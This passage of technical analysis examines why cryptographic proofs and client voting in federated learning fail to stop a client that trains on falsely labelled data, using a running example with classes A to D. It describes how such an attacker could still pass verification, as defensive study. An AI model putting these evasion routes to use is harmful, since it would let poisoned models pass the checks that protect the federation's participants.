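A proof could establish that a client's predictions came from a model the client had committed to in advance. This would prevent the client from inventing predictions, or from passing a test with one model and sharing predictions from another. But an attacker that had trained its model on false labels could still produce a valid proof, because the model did make those predictions.

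A client could also prove that its model reaches a certain accuracy on a given test set without revealing the network, which Bristle's test does not allow. The proof's value would still depend on the test set. If the attacker chose it, the proof would be no more informative than RHFL's private loss, and if it covered only A and B, the attacker in the example could prove its 90% accuracy.

Proofs can also cover training. *Zkfhed* uses them to verify that training data come from trusted organisations and that the computations follow the agreed procedure. This would stop a client from changing labels after an organisation had certified them, but it would not stop an organisation from certifying false labels. The proof in Wen and colleagues' protocol instead covers the server's weighted sum, which can be correct even when some of the predictions in it are false.

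Voters, like individual judges, can't test a model on classes they have no examples of. If seven of ten voters have only A and B and the other three have only C and D, a simple majority would vote to keep the example's attacker and expel its specialist. The federation could let only clients with examples of C vote on how well a model recognises C. But attackers could then falsely claim to have such examples, as they can with prototypes, unless voters also had to prove where their data came from.
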